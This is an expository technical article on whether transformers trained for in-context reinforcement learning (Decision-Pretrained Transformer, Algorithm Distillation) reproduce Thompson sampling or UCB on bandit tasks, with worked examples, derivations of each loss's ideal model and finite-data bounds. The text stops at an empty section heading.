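# Do in-context reinforcement-learning transformers implement Thompson sampling or UCB, and can their next action be predicted?

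## Bandits, exploration rules and transformers that learn in context

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more numerical reward in the long run. Usually a training algorithm updates the weights of a neural network as experience comes in. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) keeps the weights fixed. The network receives as input a record of its actions and rewards so far in the current task (the interaction history, or context), and its choices improve as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016 and credits the term to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The common explanation, which the survey presents as a hypothesis, is that pretraining leaves the network with a reinforcement-learning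 algorithm that runs in its forward pass, the single computation from input to output.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, count a network as doing in-context reinforcement learning only if its context contains evidence about the task and that evidence changes its later decisions in a useful direction while its weights stay fixed. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, can meet this requirement, but which algorithm they end up following is an open question. The two usual candidates, Thompson sampling and the family of upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules, come from the study of the bandit problem, which is much older and simpler.

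### The bandit problem and regret

A multi-armed bandit is a task with a fixed set of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm's rewards come from its own distribution, which the agent does not know, and the task does not change from one step to the next. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a book on the problem and its many variants.

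Each pull earns a reward and also determines what the agent learns. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes earning reward and gathering information as competing goals. This conflict is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. An agent that always pulls the arm with the best record may stay with a mediocre arm because a better one had an unlucky start. But if it keeps checking the other arms, it forgoes reward whenever they are worse.

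Regret measures the total cost. If $\mu_a$ is the true mean reward of arm $a$, and $\mu^*$ the mean of the best arm, then the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm pulled at step $t$. With two arms that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a hundred pulls of the worse arm cost ten successes in expectation. The formula uses true means, so only somebody who built the task can compute it; the agent itself never sees its regret. What matters most is the shape of the curve. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent is still making the same mistake at the end as at the beginning. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than that, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

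In many tasks, the agent's situation also changes as it acts. The standard model for these tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and, in the finite version, a horizon after which the episode ends. A policy maps each state to a distribution over actions. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses an MDP named Dark Room, a 10 by 10 grid with a goal in an unknown square. The agent sees only its own coordinates and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and a horizon of one step. Most of what follows concerns bandits, because one can work out exactly what a given algorithm would do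 next in them.

### The exploration rules, worked through one history

Suppose a bandit has two arms whose rewards are 0 or 1. After twelve pulls, arm A has 6 successes in 10 pulls and arm B has 1 success in 2. Let $n_a$ be the number of times arm $a$ has been pulled and $\hat\mu_a$ its average reward so far, so $\hat\mu_A=0.6$ and $\hat\mu_B=0.5$. The rules below don't depend on the order of the pulls. Each arm's pull count and total reward form a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information in the history about the unknown success rates.

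Greedy choice always pulls the arm with the highest average, here A. It never explores on purpose, so it can miss the best arm permanently. Suppose one arm succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good arm fails and the bad arm succeeds. The good arm's average is then 0, while the bad arm's average always stays above 0, so the agent never goes back. It loses an average of 0.8 per step from then on, so expected regret grows linearly even though this outcome is rare. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the same figure, 0.01, as a lower bound on the chance of missing the optimal arm, but also notes that greedy choice performs fairly well when there are very many arms, because it then explores somewhat without being designed to. ε-greedy is a crude fix that pulls a random arm with a small probability ε. According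 to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), its regret still grows as $T^{2/3}$ at the best setting of ε, because the random pulls do not shift towards the better arms.

UCB rules explore where the record is thin. They add a bonus to each arm's average, large for arms with few pulls, and choose the arm with the highest total. The best-known version is UCB1, which *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) credits to Auer and co-authors. Its index is

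$$u_a=\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

with $t$ the number of pulls so far. For arm A at $t=12$ that comes to 0.6 + 0.70, or 1.30, and for arm B to 0.5 + 1.58, or 2.08. UCB1 therefore pulls B, with certainty. (An index above 1 is no contradiction: it is an optimistic score, and the bonus simply overshoots what a success rate could be.) If B fails at the next pull and the two after it, its index drops to 1.24 while A's creeps up to 1.34, and UCB1 returns to A. It never abandons an arm entirely, since $\ln t$ keeps rising and eventually lifts even a bad arm's index back to the top. These occasional revisits cost regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls.

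Softmax UCB replaces the hard maximum with a lottery weighted by the indices:

$$p_a=\frac{\exp(u_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(u_b/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp the lottery is. At $\tau=1$ the example gives A a probability of 0.32; at $\tau=0.1$ A's share falls below one in a thousand, and as $\tau$ goes to 0 the ordinary UCB rule comes back. The soft version matters here because a transformer of the usual kind ends in a softmax layer, which gives every action at least a sliver of probability, so the network can approach a hard rule and never quite reach it. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, work with a softmax form of LinUCB, a UCB rule for linear bandits. In a linear bandit each arm has a known feature vector $x_a$, and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with one unknown parameter vector shared by all arms. LinUCB estimates the parameter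 by ridge regression, giving $\hat w$, and scores each arm as

$$u_a=x_a^\top\hat w+\alpha\sqrt{x_a^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j x_{a_j}x_{a_j}^\top\Big)^{-1}x_a}.$$

The sum runs over past pulls, $\lambda$ is the regression's penalty and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. When each arm has its own separate feature, the square root reduces to $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n_a}$, so the bonus varies only with the pull count $n_a$. With shared features, pulling one arm also reduces the uncertainty about similar arms.

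Thompson sampling has no bonus. It starts from a prior, a distribution over what the task might be, and updates it to a posterior as rewards arrive. At each step it draws one possible task from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one. The probability of pulling an arm is then exactly the posterior probability that the arm is best. Starting from uniform priors on both success rates, six successes and four failures give arm A the posterior Beta(7, 5), and one of each gives arm B the posterior Beta(2, 2). The chance that B's rate lies below some value $x$ is $3x^2-2x^3$. Averaging this over A's posterior, where the mean of $x^2$ is 14/39 and the mean of $x^3$ is 3/13, gives

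$$P(A\ \text{is best})=3\cdot\frac{14}{39}-2\cdot\frac{3}{13}=\frac{8}{13}\approx 0.62.$$

So Thompson sampling pulls A with probability 8/13 and B with probability 5/13. Posterior sampling is a more general name for the same idea, which also applies to MDPs. The agent draws a complete task from the posterior, follows the best policy for that task for one episode, updates the posterior with that episode, and draws again.

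Here is the one history under all the rules:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| UCB1 | 1.30 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Softmax UCB1, τ = 1 | 1.30 | 2.08 | 0.32 |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(2, 2) | 0.62 |

The names in the left column can refer to different versions of a rule. Lee and colleagues compared their transformer with a UCB rule whose bonus is $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, choosing the constant after trying several plausible values. On the history above, that rule also picks B, by 1.21 to 0.92, but it returns to A after one failure of B, whereas UCB1 returns after three.

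Thompson sampling similarly needs a stated prior before it can predict the next action, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* in effect treats the prior as a parameter of the algorithm. Lee and colleagues' own Thompson sampler assumes Gaussian priors with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12 and rewards with Gaussian noise. Given these twelve pulls and the noise level of 0.3 from their main bandit experiments, it would choose A about 68% of the time. A lopsided prior changes the probability much more. If past tasks suggest that arm B is usually good, and its prior is therefore Beta(3, 1), the probability of choosing A falls from 8/13 (about 0.62) to 9/26 (about 0.35). Laskin and colleagues trained on bandits that would justify a lopsided prior, since in 95% of cases the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward.

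### How the transformers are trained and used

Two training methods dominate this literature, and both are supervised. The transformer outputs a probability for each action, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled action. Lin and colleagues describe both methods in one framework, where one algorithm acts in the task to produce the history and another supplies the labels. They define an algorithm as any map from a history and a current state to a distribution over actions, so a trained transformer is also an algorithm.

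In Algorithm Distillation (AD), the method of Laskin and colleagues, the same algorithm produces both the histories in the transformer's input and the action labels. The researchers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the source, on many separate tasks and save each complete learning history, from the first unskilled attempts to competent play. The transformer receives a stretch of such a history and the current observation, and it is trained to predict the source algorithm's next action. For a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls, the source was a UCB algorithm. For small grid worlds like Dark Room, it was A3C, which trains a neural-network policy with many copies of the agent running in parallel, and the researchers collected 2,000 learning histories from it.

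The stretch of history has to be long because the source's policy barely changes within one episode. A network that sees only one episode can copy the current policy but cannot learn how it improves. In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues needed contexts of two to four episodes to get a near-optimal learner.

At deployment, the context starts empty. The network outputs action probabilities, the program samples an action from them, the environment returns a reward, and the program adds the new step to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out, so late in a long task an AD agent's context may no longer contain the whole record.

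The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues separates the history from the label. Its training data come from a loop:

1. Draw a task from the task prior, the distribution of training tasks.
2. Generate a set of interactions with that task. The behaviour behind them can be random, expert, or the output of some learning algorithm.
3. Draw a query state, meaning a state in which the network will have to choose. A bandit has only one.
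4. Attach the label: the optimal action for the query state in that task.

The label requires knowledge the agent will not have, but it is available during training because whoever draws the arms' means knows which is highest. Where nobody knows the optimal action, the actions of a separately trained agent can be used instead. The label does not depend on what the recorded agent did next, so a history of random pulls gets the same label as an expert's history from the same task. The transformer is trained to predict that label at every length of the history.

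In the basic bandit experiment, Lee and colleagues used five arms with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and recorded up to 500 pulls per task. The network was tiny by current standards, with four layers, four attention heads per layer and an embedding size of 32, and was trained on 100,000 examples. They shuffled the recorded pulls and left out positional encodings, the signals that mark each item's place in the sequence, because order carries no information in this task. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) did include learned positional encodings in the DPT they trained and tested for *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*

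DPT can be used offline or online. Offline, the network receives a fixed set of previously collected interactions, and Lee and colleagues take its most probable action. Online, it starts with no data and gathers its own, and they sample each action from its output. Suppose the network receives the twelve pulls above and gives A a probability of 8/13. Offline, the agent always pulls A, as a greedy rule would. Online, it pulls B with probability 5/13. All of DPT's randomised exploration comes from this sampling, since nothing in the training loss rewards exploration. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised training, sampling actions this way amounts to posterior sampling.

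### What "implements Thompson sampling" can mean

People who write that a transformer "implements Thompson sampling" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

The weakest claim is that the transformer matches Thompson sampling's regret, meaning that it loses about as much reward across many test tasks. This claim is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to read too much into, because two agents can repeatedly choose different actions and still finish with nearly the same total regret. For both UCB and Thompson sampling, regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, up to a constant factor, with $K$ arms and $T$ steps, which is close to the best guarantee any algorithm can have. Yet on the twelve-pull history, UCB1 is certain to pull B, while Thompson sampling is more likely to pull A.

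Equal action probabilities is a much stronger claim: given any history, the transformer assigns each action the probability that Thompson sampling, with a stated prior, would assign it. The natural measure of failure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two arms it is just the difference in the probability of A, so on the example greedy choice stands 0.38 away from Thompson sampling and UCB1 stands 0.62 away. Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler in these behavioural terms. There must be some prior over an unknown parameter $\theta$, and some fixed rule $\mathcal K(a\mid\theta)$ for acting once $\theta$ is known, such that for every history $D$

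$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int \mathcal K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

This is Thompson sampling if $\mathcal K$ always takes the best action for $\theta$, and Bayesian imitation if $\mathcal K$ copies some other behaviour suited to $\theta$. The second case covers AD.

"Any history" includes histories that the rule itself would never produce. UCB1 would never produce the twelve-pull record, for example. Before A's tenth pull, B's index would have been at least 2.05 and A's at most 1.40, whatever the order of successes, so UCB1 would have pulled B. A transformer distilled from UCB1's logs therefore has no such history in its training data, and could match UCB1 on every history UCB1 produces while acting quite differently on this one. The training data for a DPT trained on randomly collected pulls includes many lopsided records like it.

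The remaining claim, about mechanism, is that quantities inside the network track each arm's count and total, later layers turn them into something like a posterior, and the output is computed from that. Chen and colleagues deliberately left mechanism out of their behavioural definition. A network could fully satisfy it while arriving at 8/13 through an unknown formula or by interpolating between memorised cases. The literal procedure of Thompson sampling, drawing random success rates and comparing them, also fits a transformer poorly. With fixed weights and input, a transformer's forward pass ordinarily gives the same output every time, and randomness enters only when the program samples an action afterwards. A network that matches Thompson sampling therefore has to directly compute the probability that each arm is best, which is harder than drawing one set of success rates and comparing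 them.

If two agents have the same action probabilities after every history they can reach, and both sample their actions from those probabilities, they will generate the same distribution of histories and so have the same expected regret in every task. But agents with equal expected regret can still have different action probabilities, and even agents with the same probabilities can compute them in different ways.

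The claim about action probabilities is the one that matters in practice to someone overseeing such an agent. A person or program monitoring the agent may have access to the interaction history but not the network's weights. Given the algorithm the network follows, can the monitor compute the agent's next-action distribution from that history alone?

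## What each training objective makes the ideal model do

Each training loss has an optimal output for every history, which can be derived without training a network. The ideal DPT model does Thompson sampling with the task prior as its prior, and the ideal AD model reproduces whichever algorithm generated its training histories. Real networks fall short of these ideals, but the derivations give a reference algorithm to compare them with and show which details of the training data can change the ideal algorithm.

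### DPT's loss and Thompson sampling

Take the twelve-pull record again (6 successes in 10 pulls for arm A, 1 in 2 for arm B) and suppose that every training task had two success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a large enough training set, many tasks will have produced exactly this record. A is the better arm in 8/13 of them and B in the other 5/13, since those are the posterior probabilities. The network receives the same input in all these cases and so has to give the same output, while the label is sometimes A and sometimes B. If it gives A the probability $q$, its average loss on them is

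$$-\tfrac{8}{13}\ln q-\tfrac{5}{13}\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.693 at $q=0.5$ and 1.78 at $q=0.99$. Its minimum, 0.666, is at exactly $q=8/13$. Complete certainty about A would make the loss infinite, because B is sometimes the right answer.

The same holds for any history $D$ and any number of arms. Let $p(a\mid D)$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is optimal and $q(a\mid D)$ the network's output. The expected loss splits into two parts:

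$$-\sum_a p(a\mid D)\log q(a\mid D)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the best output is $p$ itself. Thompson sampling picks arm $a$ with probability $p(a\mid D)$, so if actions are sampled from an ideal DPT's output, they have the same distribution as Thompson sampling's next action after every history.

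Log loss trains the network to output probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about the correct action, and sampling from those probabilities makes the agent explore. If training had rewarded only how often the network's top guess was correct, the best policy would be to name A every time, and the agent would explore only by accident.

The ideal DPT gets its prior from the training tasks, without anyone specifying it. It therefore differs slightly from the Thompson sampler that Lee and colleagues used as a comparison, whose Gaussian prior only approximates the uniform one behind their training tasks. On the twelve-pull record, the ideal DPT would give A a probability of about 67%, compared with the sampler's 68%.

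The derivation assumes that the network reaches the minimum. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and support it with a standard bound for maximum-likelihood training. Suppose the network is one of $|\mathcal F|$ possible functions, one of which is exactly right, and trains on $N$ independent examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared sum of the absolute errors in its action probabilities, averaged over training histories, is at most $8\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/N$. This bound goes to zero as $N$ grows, but slowly. By a rough count, their bandit network has 50,000 weights. If each weight can take $2^{16}$ values, then $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is about 555,000, and 100,000 examples give a bound of 44 on a quantity that can never exceed 4. Guaranteeing a typical total variation distance of 0.05 would take about 440 million examples. Networks often do much better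 than such bounds, so a loose bound doesn't imply a poor fit. But the equivalence with Thompson sampling depends on an assumption about training that only an experiment can check.

### Whole episodes and Theorem 1

In an MDP, posterior sampling keeps to one sampled task for a whole episode, so its choices within the episode are consistent. DPT's ordinary training does not produce this consistency. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has five steps to reach a goal five squares away, which is equally likely to be at the left or right end. With posterior sampling, the agent draws one end and walks straight to it, so it reaches the goal half the time. An ideal DPT that answers for each square separately gives left and right a probability of 1/2 each at every square, since nothing in its data favours either end. It draws a new action at each step, so the chance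 of five correct moves in a row is 1/32.

Lee and colleagues close this gap in their theory by changing the pretraining. Besides the query state and the dataset $D$, the network receives a list $\xi_h$ of states, each with its optimal action in the current task. The states come from a distribution that does not depend on the task, and labelling them takes no further interaction with it. At deployment, the agent's own choices so far in the episode take the place of the list. If $\pi^*_\tau$ is the optimal policy for task $\tau$, the posterior becomes

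$$P(\tau\mid D,\xi_h)\;\propto\;P(\tau\mid D)\prod_{i=1}^{h}\pi^*_\tau(a_i\mid s_i).$$

When optimal policies are deterministic, each factor in the product is 1 or 0, so the list rules out every task in which an earlier choice would have been a mistake. In the corridor, a first step to the left rules out the task with the goal on the right, and the agent always goes left after that. It has learned nothing about the real goal, but it treats its own random choice as if an expert had made it. The effect is the same as keeping one sampled task.

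Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues covers this modified version. For any current task $\tau_c$, any earlier data $D$ and any sequence $\xi_H$ of states and actions over an episode of $H$ steps,

$$P_{\mathrm{PS}}(\xi_H\mid D,\tau_c)=P_{\mathrm{DPT}}(\xi_H\mid D,\tau_c),$$

where the posterior sampler (PS) uses the task prior. The proof goes by induction over the steps of the episode: the first action has the same distribution under both methods, and if the first $h-1$ steps do, so does the next. It needs the network to reproduce the training distribution's conditional probabilities exactly, for every combination of query state, dataset and list. It also needs training data varied enough to give each of those combinations some probability, because the loss puts no constraint on the output for an input that never occurs. And the data must be compliant, a condition on how the data collector chose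 its actions.

Known guarantees for posterior sampling then carry over to the ideal DPT. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, its expected regret grows no faster than $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ up to logarithmic factors. If some test tasks are up to $\mathcal C$ times as common as they were in training, the bound grows by a factor of $\mathcal C$. Lee and colleagues also show that, in linear bandits, the ideal DPT can have a better regret bound than the algorithm that collected its training data. Suppose a Thompson sampler that ignores the arms' features collects all the data. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|K}$ for $|\mathcal A|$ arms and $K$ pulls. The ideal DPT trained on this data has a bound of order $d\sqrt K$, where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. This is much smaller when there are many arms and few dimensions. The sampler supplies only pulls and rewards,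 while the ideal DPT's prior comes from the training tasks. Since all of these tasks are linear, the ideal DPT can also learn about the other arms from each reward.

For bandits, an episode is a single step and the list is always empty, so the theorem describes DPT as people train it, apart from the assumption of perfect fit. For MDPs, the theorem describes a version that uses the list, but Lee and colleagues ran their Dark Room experiments without it, which they call a convenient approximation. In the published paper, they add that they could have implemented the version with the list, but that it leaves some awkward design choices open. In some Dark Room runs, they also replaced the optimal labels with actions from agents trained separately on each task by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ideal output is then the posterior average of what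 those agents would do, which matches posterior sampling only as far as the agents are optimal.

### When the recorded actions give the answer away

The calculation of 8/13 used the rewards in the record and ignored the fact that somebody chose to pull A ten times and B twice. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the data collector had access to. The probability of a bandit record in task $\tau$ is a product of reward terms and choice terms,

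$$P(D\mid\tau)=\prod_i P_\tau(r_i\mid a_i)\;c(a_i\mid D_{i-1},\tau),$$

where $c$ is the collector's rule for choosing the next arm. Lee and colleagues call the data compliant if the choice terms do not depend on $\tau$ once the earlier record is given. Those terms are then the same for every task and cancel when Bayes' rule compares tasks, so only the rewards count as evidence.

Their Proposition 6.4 follows directly. Two compliant collectors that can produce the same set of records lead to the same ideal DPT, even if one pulls arms at random and the other runs Thompson sampling. In their main bandit experiment, Lee and colleagues favoured one arm in many records, but they picked that arm at random, so the data remained compliant. A UCB1 collector also complies, but the proposition does not make it interchangeable with a random one, because UCB1 cannot produce all the same records. It never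 produces the twelve-pull record, for example, so a DPT trained only on UCB1 data could output anything for that record without raising its loss.

Expert-biased data violate the condition. Suppose the collector knows which arm is best, pulls it half the time and pulls at random otherwise. With two arms, the best one then gets 75% of the pulls. Ten pulls of A and two of B are $3^8=6{,}561$ times as likely if A is the best arm than if B is. This raises the odds in favour of A from 8:5 to 52,488:5 and lowers the ideal model's probability for B from 5/13 to about 1 in 10,500, although the rewards are unchanged. That posterior is correct for tasks recorded this way, but sampling from it is no longer Thompson sampling on the rewards, because the pull counts are now also evidence about which arm is best. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why a DPT they trained on expert-biased data behaved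 more like a cautious rule that avoids rarely tried arms.

Such a model can go wrong when it collects its own data. Suppose it first pulls A at random, and A fails. Based on the reward alone, A is the better arm with probability 1/3. But the model also treats its random choice as if an expert had made it. In training, a pull of A was three times as likely when A was best, so the choice raises the odds for A from 1:2 to 3:2. The ideal model therefore gives A a probability of 0.6, even though its only pull failed.

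A collector can also break compliance unintentionally. Lee and colleagues list PPO as a compliant collector, which it is when the record contains everything PPO learned from, but their own PPO experiment in Dark Room does not meet this condition. They trained each PPO agent for 1,000 episodes, and each context they sampled from the results held only 100 steps, the length of one episode. Late in training, the agent heads for the goal because of earlier episodes that the context leaves out, so its first moves show where the goal is before any reward appears. The ideal model for those data therefore treats actions as evidence, and Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

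### AD reproduces its source

In AD, the label is the source algorithm's next action. By the same argument about the loss as for DPT, the ideal output after history $x$ is the proportion of times the source chose each action after $x$. If the source's choice depends only on that history, this proportion is the source's action distribution, $\phi(a\mid x)$. An ideal AD model trained on UCB1 histories therefore follows UCB1, and one trained on ε-greedy histories explores at random with probability ε. Lin and colleagues point out that a model copying a poor source will perform poorly however many histories it is trained on.

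When the source algorithm is Thompson sampling, AD's ideal model also does Thompson sampling, so AD and DPT can end up with the same ideal model. Their priors can still differ, because AD copies the source's prior, even if that prior is wrong for the training tasks, while DPT takes its prior from those tasks.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the same ideal model and then expand it by Bayes' rule over tasks $M$:

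$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,M).$$

They conclude that AD performs posterior sampling. Their formula is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion when the history is complete. They define the source as a mapping from a history to action probabilities, without access to the task. Each term $P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$ therefore equals $\phi(a\mid x)$, and because the posterior weights add up to 1, the sum reduces to the source's rule. If the source is UCB1, an AD model that copies it is therefore following UCB1, not Thompson sampling.

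A model that copies UCB1 is also not doing Bayesian imitation, although Chen and colleagues classify AD that way. A posterior average of a fixed rule $\mathcal K(a\mid\theta)$ can give arm B a probability of 1 only if $\mathcal K$ always picks B in every task that is still possible. Further rewards can rule tasks out but cannot add new ones, so B's probability would have to stay at 1. But UCB1 will pull B with certainty and, after a few failures, pull A with certainty.

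The sum over tasks does matter when the context leaves out part of the history, as in the partial histories that Laskin and colleagues used for training. Because the source had access to the missing steps and the network does not, the ideal model averages the source's choices over what those steps might have been. That average depends on the posterior over tasks. Ma and colleagues tested an extreme case by inserting meaningless steps with zero reward halfway through a bandit task. An AD transformer with a short context, trained on UCB histories, no longer had the earlier pulls in its context and had to explore the arms again.

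The choice of label can also make AD behave differently from its source. Lee and colleagues trained their AD baseline to predict the source's action many episodes later instead of at the next step. They attribute this practice to Laskin and colleagues and say it produces faster learners. In Dark Room, a gap of 100 episodes worked best of the three they tried. The source's later actions depend on rewards it has not yet received, which depend on the task, so the terms of the sum no longer reduce to one rule. If the gap is long enough for the source to have found the optimal policy in every task, the label is the optimal action and the ideal model is the same as DPT's. An ideal bandit network trained to predict which arm UCB1 will pull many thousands of pulls later would therefore come close to Thompson sampling.

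### Histories from several sources

Suppose the training set mixes learning histories from several source algorithms and nothing in the input identifies them. The ideal model then has to infer the source. Let source $k$ supply a share $w_k$ of the histories and choose according to $\phi_k$. Since the rewards depend only on the task and the arm pulled, they cancel, and the evidence about the source comes entirely from the choices:

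$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\phi_k(a\mid x),\qquad P(k\mid x)\;\propto\;w_k\prod_i\phi_k(a_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the history before choice $i$. In a two-armed example, half the histories come from UCB1 and half from Thompson sampling with uniform priors. The first pull, of arm A, succeeds. UCB1 then always pulls B, because it tries every arm once before using its index, while Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 1/3. The ideal model averages these and gives B a probability of 2/3, which matches neither algorithm.

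The model then treats its own choice at this point as evidence about the source. If the program draws A, that rules out UCB1, and the model is a pure Thompson sampler for the rest of the task. If it draws B, the probability that the source is UCB1 rises to 3/4. Over many tasks, about half the runs will be exact UCB1 runs and half exact Thompson-sampling runs, so the average regret will be halfway between the two. Someone who plotted only the regret curve might wrongly conclude that the network had learned a compromise rule.

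With mixed sources, the order of pulls also affects the ideal model's prediction. Suppose arm A has succeeded on both of its pulls and arm B has failed on its only pull. If the order was A, B, A, both sources could have produced it, and the ideal model gives a probability of 0.98 that A is pulled next. If the order was A, A, B, UCB1 could not have produced it, and the probability is 0.90. Each arm's count and total are therefore no longer sufficient for predicting the next action, although they are still sufficient for estimating the success rates.

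Even a single source can be a mixture in this sense. Laskin and colleagues distilled several sources, including A3C, a neural-network learner. A3C starts each run from random weights, which the recorded history does not include. Two runs with identical histories can therefore have different policies, and the ideal AD model averages over those policies.

### Finite data and the distribution ratio

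Lin and colleagues analyze AD and DPT in a common framework and ask how close training on finitely many histories comes to the ideal. They call the algorithm that generates the histories the context algorithm and the one that generates the labels the expert. The expert may have information the network lacks, such as the identity of the task or the rest of the history. The ideal model computes the reduced algorithm, which averages the expert's action probabilities over everything the history so far leaves uncertain. The reduced algorithm is the source algorithm itself for AD and Thompson sampling for DPT. The framework also covers a variant of DPT in which the optimal action is unknown and the expert estimates it from the complete history. This variant also leads to Thompson sampling, provided the estimated labels roughly follow the posterior distribution of the optimal action given the complete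 history.

Their Theorem 6 measures the remaining error with the Hellinger distance, defined for two action distributions by

$$D_H(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2}.$$

It is never smaller than the total variation distance. On the twelve-pull record, greedy choice lies 0.66 from Thompson sampling by this measure and 0.38 by total variation. Write $\hat\pi$ for the trained network's rule and $\bar\pi$ for the reduced algorithm. With $n$ training histories of $T$ steps each, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

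$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_H(\hat\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)\right]\le c\,T\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The constant $c$ is universal, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of networks, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in that class is from $\bar\pi$. The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on whether a transformer of reasonable size can compute the rule. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference in total reward has a similar bound, with $T^2$ in place of $T$.

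This result concerns action probabilities directly, so it supports more than a claim about matching regret. But the expectation on the left averages over tasks from the training prior and over the histories that $\bar\pi$ would generate in them. A network could be completely wrong on a history that occurs once in a thousand runs and add only 0.001 to the average total variation distance at that step. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the highest likelihood in its class, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

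The factor $\mathcal R$, the distribution ratio, compares the histories that the target algorithm would generate with those in the training set. If the context algorithm is $\pi_0$,

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_{\bar\pi}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\bar\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}\right].$$

Training keeps the error small on histories generated by the context algorithm, and the bound holds without $\mathcal R$ when averaged over those histories. At deployment the agent generates its own histories, which may be rare in the training data, and errors on rare histories barely affect the training loss. In Algorithm Distillation (AD), the context algorithm is also the expert, so $\mathcal R=1$.

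With other data collectors, the ratio can grow exponentially. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the training data come from uniformly random pulls over five arms. At each step the expert chooses its arm with probability 1 and the random collector chooses that arm with probability 1/5, so the ratio is multiplied by 5. Over $T$ steps $\mathcal R=5^T$, which is about 9.8 million at $T=10$. Since the data term of the bound depends on $\mathcal R/n$, the same guarantee would take about 9.8 million times as many histories as when $\mathcal R=1$. When the target is Thompson sampling, as in DPT, the ratio grows more slowly at first. The average factor at each step is $5\sum_a p(a)^2$, which is 1 while all arms are equally likely and about 4 once one arm has a probability of 0.9.

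Including some of the target algorithm's own histories in the training set limits the ratio. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the training histories, $\mathcal R$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so one history in ten is enough to keep it at 10 or less. Lin and colleagues tested this with DPT-style training on five-armed bandits with 0/1 rewards, using Thompson sampling for a share of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 of the data and random pulls for the rest. Regret moved further from Thompson sampling's as the ratio rose, as the theorem predicts. But even the transformer trained only on random pulls kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps, although the worst-case ratio at 30 steps is $5^{30}$, about $10^{21}$.

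The bound is this pessimistic partly because it treats every sequence of pulls as a separate case. If an expert pulls each of five arms twice in a fixed order, random data reproduce that exact sequence once in 9.8 million histories, but they contain two pulls of each arm, in some order, about once in 86. A network that has learned to ignore order can use all the histories with those counts. Ignoring order helps less once the expert settles on one arm, because ten random pulls all land on a given arm only once in 9.8 million histories. The lopsided records in Lee and colleagues' bandit data fill this gap. The researchers drew each record's arm frequencies from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which on its own makes every combination of pull counts equally likely. Ten pulls of five arms have 1,001 such combinations, so ten pulls of one given arm would appear once in 1,001 records. The researchers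 also put extra weight on one random arm, which makes such records more common still.

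## Proofs that a transformer can compute UCB and Thompson sampling

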